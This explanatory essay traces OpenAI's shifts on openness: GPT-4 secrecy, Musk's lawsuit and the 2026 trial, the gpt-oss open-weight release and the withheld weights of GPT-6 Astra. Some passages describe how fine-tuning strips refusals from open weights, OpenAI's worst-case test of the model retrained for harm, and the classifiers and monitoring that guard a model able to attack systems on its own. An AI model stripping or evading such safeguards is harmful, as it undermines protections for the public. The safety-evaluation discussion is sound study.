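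Outsiders could still test GPT-4 by sending it questions. That can uncover failures, but without the training data it is much harder to explain them or guess where others will occur. Sutskever agreed that the idea that wider study of models would help people develop safeguards had "merit", and said OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access for this reason. But this meant OpenAI chose who examined its model, as it had with GPT-2.

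Secrecy about data may also have protected OpenAI legally, because a detailed description of the dataset would have helped anyone planning to sue. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing companies that had trained image generators on their work. When Vincent asked whether liability was one reason for withholding the data, Sutskever said that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data, though his silence doesn't show that there was any.

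The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge noted that Sutskever had ranked competition first among the reasons for secrecy, and declared OpenAI's original charter dead. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. She thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but she worried about the centralisation of power and wanted independent third parties to scrutinise decisions about release. Independent scrutiny would help because a company with both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy is badly placed to judge how much secrecy safety requires. OpenAI's plan to brief outside advisers did not solve this problem, because OpenAI would pick the advisers itself and they could not overrule it.

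### Musk's accusations

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, he posted on Twitter that he had named the organisation OpenAI because it was meant to be an open-source nonprofit and a counterweight to Google. He wrote that it had since become a closed-source company that sought maximum profit and was effectively controlled by Microsoft. In another post he said he had donated about $100 million, but at the trial he admitted that the figure was $38 million.

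Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. His complaint described a "Founding Agreement", which he drew from the founders' emails and the certificate of incorporation rather than from one signed contract. He claimed OpenAI had agreed to be a nonprofit, to open-source its technology unless safety weighed against it, and not to keep technology secret for commercial reasons. Under those terms, Sutskever's statement that competition was the main reason for GPT-4's secrecy would be close to an admission of breach. Musk withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

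OpenAI publicly replied to the first suit on 5 March 2024. It argued that its mission was to make sure everyone benefited from AGI, and that this did not require open-sourcing the technology. It cited the free version of ChatGPT as evidence of shared benefits. It also published Sutskever's 2016 email and Musk's reply, "Yup".

The email is good evidence against Musk's broadest claim, since he would probably have objected if he had believed that OpenAI had promised to open-source everything. It is a weaker defence of what OpenAI did with GPT-4. Sutskever had proposed closing because unsafe AI might spread, and Musk agreed to that. Neither mentioned closing to stay ahead of other companies. The main text of OpenAI's post also leaves out the clause about sharing everything in the short term to help with hiring.

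OpenAI also wrote that Musk wanted to turn it into a for-profit company in 2017, with himself as majority owner and chief executive, and that he suggested in 2018 that Tesla absorb it. Brockman later testified that Musk had said AI work at Tesla would have to be secret because shareholders wouldn't like it. Brockman was a defendant with about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, but if his account is accurate, Musk was willing to give up openness when he was in control.

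### The trial

The case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. By then the main claims were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, so open-sourcing was part of a larger argument about the nonprofit. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained in his opening statement that OpenAI was no longer open source, that it had turned to profit, and that Microsoft's control was growing. Musk testified that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

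Witnesses on OpenAI's side denied that Musk had set conditions. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, Brockman testified that he never heard Musk attach any to a donation. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, said the same in a video deposition, and he had less obvious reason to help OpenAI. KTVU also reports that Brockman answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI open-sourced any of its technology during Musk's time there. That answer cannot be right as reported, because OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for training AI systems by trial and error, as open source in April 2016, when Musk was co-chair.

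Sutskever testified on 11 May that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). WIRED summarised his testimony more broadly, as support for OpenAI's position that Musk had negotiated no special promises when he funded it. Only WIRED's version would cover a promise about open-sourcing. Sutskever had interests on both sides, since he held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion but had helped to remove Altman in 2023 and had since founded a competing laboratory.

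The private papers at the trial were more about money than openness. In August 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that a chance to get free of Musk could "financially" take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he was thinking about personal gain when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, but it does little to explain why OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 six years later.

OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Musk did not believe in the principle he was suing over. William Savitt questioned him about the "Yup" email, then asked whether xAI, the company Musk founded in 2023, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model, Grok. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he also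 agreed that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy told the jury that if Musk thought AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, he would have set up xAI as one.

This is a fair argument about Musk's sincerity, and it makes him less likely to have made his donations conditional on openness. But it doesn't show what OpenAI promised, because a promise can bind whoever made it even if the other party behaves no better.

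Musk's record is also mixed. In March 2024, less than three weeks after he first sued OpenAI, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. At that point OpenAI had released no language model weights since GPT-2. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, but by then it was already selling Grok 4. Neither release included the training data. xAI has shared more than OpenAI did in those years, but it has kept its best models closed, apparently for the same commercial reasons.

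The lawyers also argued over OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which in 2015 had committed it to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable". According to KTVU's rough notes of a lawyer's closing argument, Altman had said that OpenAI publicly amended the certificate in 2022 and removed the open-source wording to avoid speeding up competitors. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring from legal experts, nonprofits and former employees, quotes OpenAI's purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Those words are not in the 2015 certificate, so OpenAI did rewrite the purpose clause at some point, but the date and the reason rest on the KTVU notes.

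Under OpenAI's first bylaws, donors had no say in such changes, because the directors were the only members and the members voted on any amendment to the certificate. The reported reason is also ambiguous, since a laboratory might want to slow its competitors to have more time for safety work or to earn more money.

### A verdict on timing

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The legal time limits were two to three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had testified that he waited because there had been no breach before Microsoft's large investment of 2023, and that thinking someone might steal your car is different from someone stealing it. But he had already complained about openness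 in September 2020, when Microsoft got its exclusive licence to GPT-3 and he tweeted that this seemed like the opposite of open.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought such findings could be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

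The certificate's wording was so loose that keeping GPT-4's details secret did not clearly breach it, and the founders' emails show that they expected to share less over time. The strongest evidence against OpenAI is its mission page from around 2017, where it promised not to keep information private "for private benefit" and allowed secrecy only for safety reasons. In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was keeping GPT-4's details private mainly because of competition. OpenAI could answer that its income pays for a mission that benefits everyone, so the benefit is not private. But by then some of that income was owed to investors and employees, and the mission page made no exception for them. A court might still have decided that a statement on a website creates no duty to a donor.

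## Why did OpenAI release open weights again in 2025?

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’*. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, so other companies could run a strong model without paying OpenAI.

During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, a user asked Sam Altman about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025), but the headlines omitted both qualifications. Less than two years earlier, Ilya Sutskever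 had said that OpenAI was wrong to have been so open.

In the same session, Altman called DeepSeek's model very good and predicted that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. A smaller lead weakens the commercial case for secrecy, because a company loses little by giving away a model if customers can already download one nearly as good from a rival.

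OpenAI announced at the end of March that it would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said the reason was customers' needs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Start-ups and developers wanted to retrain models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. An API cannot fully meet those needs because customers have to send their data to OpenAI's servers. Industry insiders gave Fortune (2025) similar reasons, and added that OpenAI found a wholly closed approach harder to justify as competitors caught up.

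In July Altman announced the release's second delay in four weeks and gave no new date. According to Particle News, he wanted more time to test high-risk areas because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. This was a sound reason to wait, but there may have been others. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* attributed the delays to refinement as well as safety testing, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, in the week of the second delay.

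### The gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small networks, or experts, and the model picks four of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, which makes it cheap to run. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, so the larger model fits on one high-end graphics processor and the smaller one on a good laptop. These figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

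| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |
| Graduate-level science questions answered correctly, without tools | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions answered wrongly, without web search | 78.2% | 91.4% |

*Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model performed close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed reasoning models, and that the smaller one matched the older o3-mini. Both invented facts more often than o4-mini, which OpenAI attributed to their size, and users could more easily get them to ignore a developer's instructions. OpenAI's best closed models were already stronger, and it released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss.

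The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the gpt-oss models. OpenAI also disclosed their size and design, the type of processor it trained them on, and the 2.1 million processor-hours it took to train the larger one. It had withheld all of this for GPT-4. But it kept the training data and training code for gpt-oss private, so outsiders can't rebuild the models or check what they learned from. This makes them open-weight models rather than open source in the strict sense.

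Other developers also release model weights without fully describing their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its data as fully as the standard definition of open source requires. However, a Swiss public consortium has shown that full disclosure is possible by releasing a model with its weights, data and training code.

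### Wider access and Chinese competition

Altman said at the launch that OpenAI wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025). In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned emerging markets and small organisations that could not afford or adapt closed models. It also said that wide access to open models made in the United States would help to expand "democratic AI rails". In 2015 the founders had feared a single dominant AI and hoped that many AIs would check one another. OpenAI did not repeat that argument in the 2025 announcement, and presented openness partly as a way to compete over whose models the world builds on.

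OpenAI had a business interest in that contest. Newsio (2025) described the release as a bet that wider access would attract more developers to OpenAI and strengthen it against Chinese rivals. Greg Brockman called the models "complementary to our other products", according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI's announcement referred users who wanted images or built-in tools to the paid API.

The founders' emails reveal motives for openness in 2015 that they did not give in public. The evidence for 2025 is public statements and timing, which suggest that OpenAI wanted to release a model because of competition and customer demand. Safety testing then determined whether and when it could release one.

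gpt-oss had limited success as a response to Chinese competition. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its rankings don't count people who run gpt-oss on their own machines.

### The worst-case fine-tuning test

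OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Developers of earlier open models had mostly measured how often the released version refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. All five authors worked at OpenAI.

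OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a model like OpenAI's from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they retrained copies of the larger model to almost never refuse requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They did not release these copies.

OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for grading dangerous capabilities, as the standard. A model rates High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, which is very hard to do when outsiders can retrain the model.

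The retrained model scored above the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on a test of practical knowledge, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. But OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology, so the margin below High may have been small.

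The cybersecurity tests used contests in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Retraining gpt-oss improved its results so little that the gain could have been chance, and it still scored below o3. Every model failed in the five simulated networks that required a complete attack. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on promising ideas, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. The low cybersecurity rating therefore depended on general weaknesses that developers were working to remove from their next models.

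OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, hoping to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also tested this safeguard by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction, and found no substantial effect.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to ask questions. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test built from laboratory procedures that were not available online. It declined to rerun every test with more elaborate software around the model because it expected little gain. The reviewers had no say over the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group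 concluded that the retrained model did not reach High, and under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leaders had the final decision.

A test like this can only measure what attackers could do with the methods and money available in mid-2025, but the weights stay public indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a later attacker might draw more capability from the model than they did.

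### How much danger did the release add?

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models already available. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from DeepSeek's model, withholding gpt-oss prevents little harm and denies everyone else a useful tool. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and found that on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well. It had not retrained the Chinese models to be harmful, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. This makes its conclusion that gpt-oss adds little danger more credible.

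However, the result depended on when the comparison was made. At first the main rival was a version of DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. While OpenAI was still testing, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer. Chinese releases gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish and also reduced the danger that publishing would add.

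Judging releases by marginal risk alone has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 version with the last, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 45. If five developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the last, the fifth model reaches 60, even though each developer can truthfully report that its model added little.

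Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump, and wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold sets an absolute limit, but it binds only OpenAI. If another developer publishes a model above that threshold, the marginal-risk argument will favour releasing models that the threshold rules out.

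### OpenAI's position in 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the two models that classify content under a policy the user writes. In August 2026 it used one of the original models, gpt-oss-120b, to demonstrate the speed of its own chip, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

Chinese developers had moved much further by then. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters introduced in July 2026, ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models.

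OpenAI's public statements on open weights that month were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that open models belonged within a national framework, which the company did not describe. The next day Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI then signed an open letter defending open weights, after Microsoft, Nvidia and others had published it.

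Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Altman had said in January 2025 that not all his colleagues agreed with him, and that was evidently still true.

Critics of restrictions suspected that supporters were acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, argued that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that restrictions would hurt research, because scientists can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones.

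But a company can also gain from defending open weights. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that OpenAI may have feared a government with the power to decide which models companies could offer.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The founders' critics had raised similar doubts a decade earlier. In Anthropic's statement, he gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it too would benefit from stricter treatment of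 open ones.

Altman explained his position more clearly in an interview with POLITICO in October. According to a summary in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he supported testing and limits for the most advanced models but opposed licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. He thought AI could go wrong through loss of control, or through too much power gathering in a few hands in the name of safety. The second worry resembles the one he had in 2015, when he promised to share everything OpenAI developed. His position in 2026 was more modest, as he defended wide access but accepted restrictions on the strongest models.

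### Why OpenAI is unlikely to release Astra's weights

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. It was the first model to receive that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human direction. In one evaluation it found two such flaws and used them in its attack. A year earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had both failed every simulated network attack.

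OpenAI released Astra two days later, but only through its own services. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that look for misuse, monitoring that can stop a task midway, and tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. OpenAI therefore isolated its internal systems and encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

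OpenAI did not discuss open weights in either document, but the fairly clear implication is that it could hardly publish Astra's weights and still meet its own requirements. The classifiers, monitoring and access limits work only while the model runs on servers that OpenAI or a trusted partner controls. Training a model to refuse is the one safeguard that would remain in published weights, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had shown how completely an attacker could remove it. That will remain a barrier unless someone finds a way to make safeguards survive retraining. The same problem starts at the High rating, which OpenAI had applied to models in cybersecurity since February 2026. OpenAI can keep releasing open models below that level, but they will fall further behind its best models.

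Other developers may soon release comparable open models. In September 2026 Mozilla cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own calculation gave 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but Epoch AI's estimate is independent of it. If the same gap holds for hacking ability, which neither estimate measured separately, people could download a model as capable as Astra in early 2027. OpenAI's decision to keep Astra's weights private would then have given defenders only a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.
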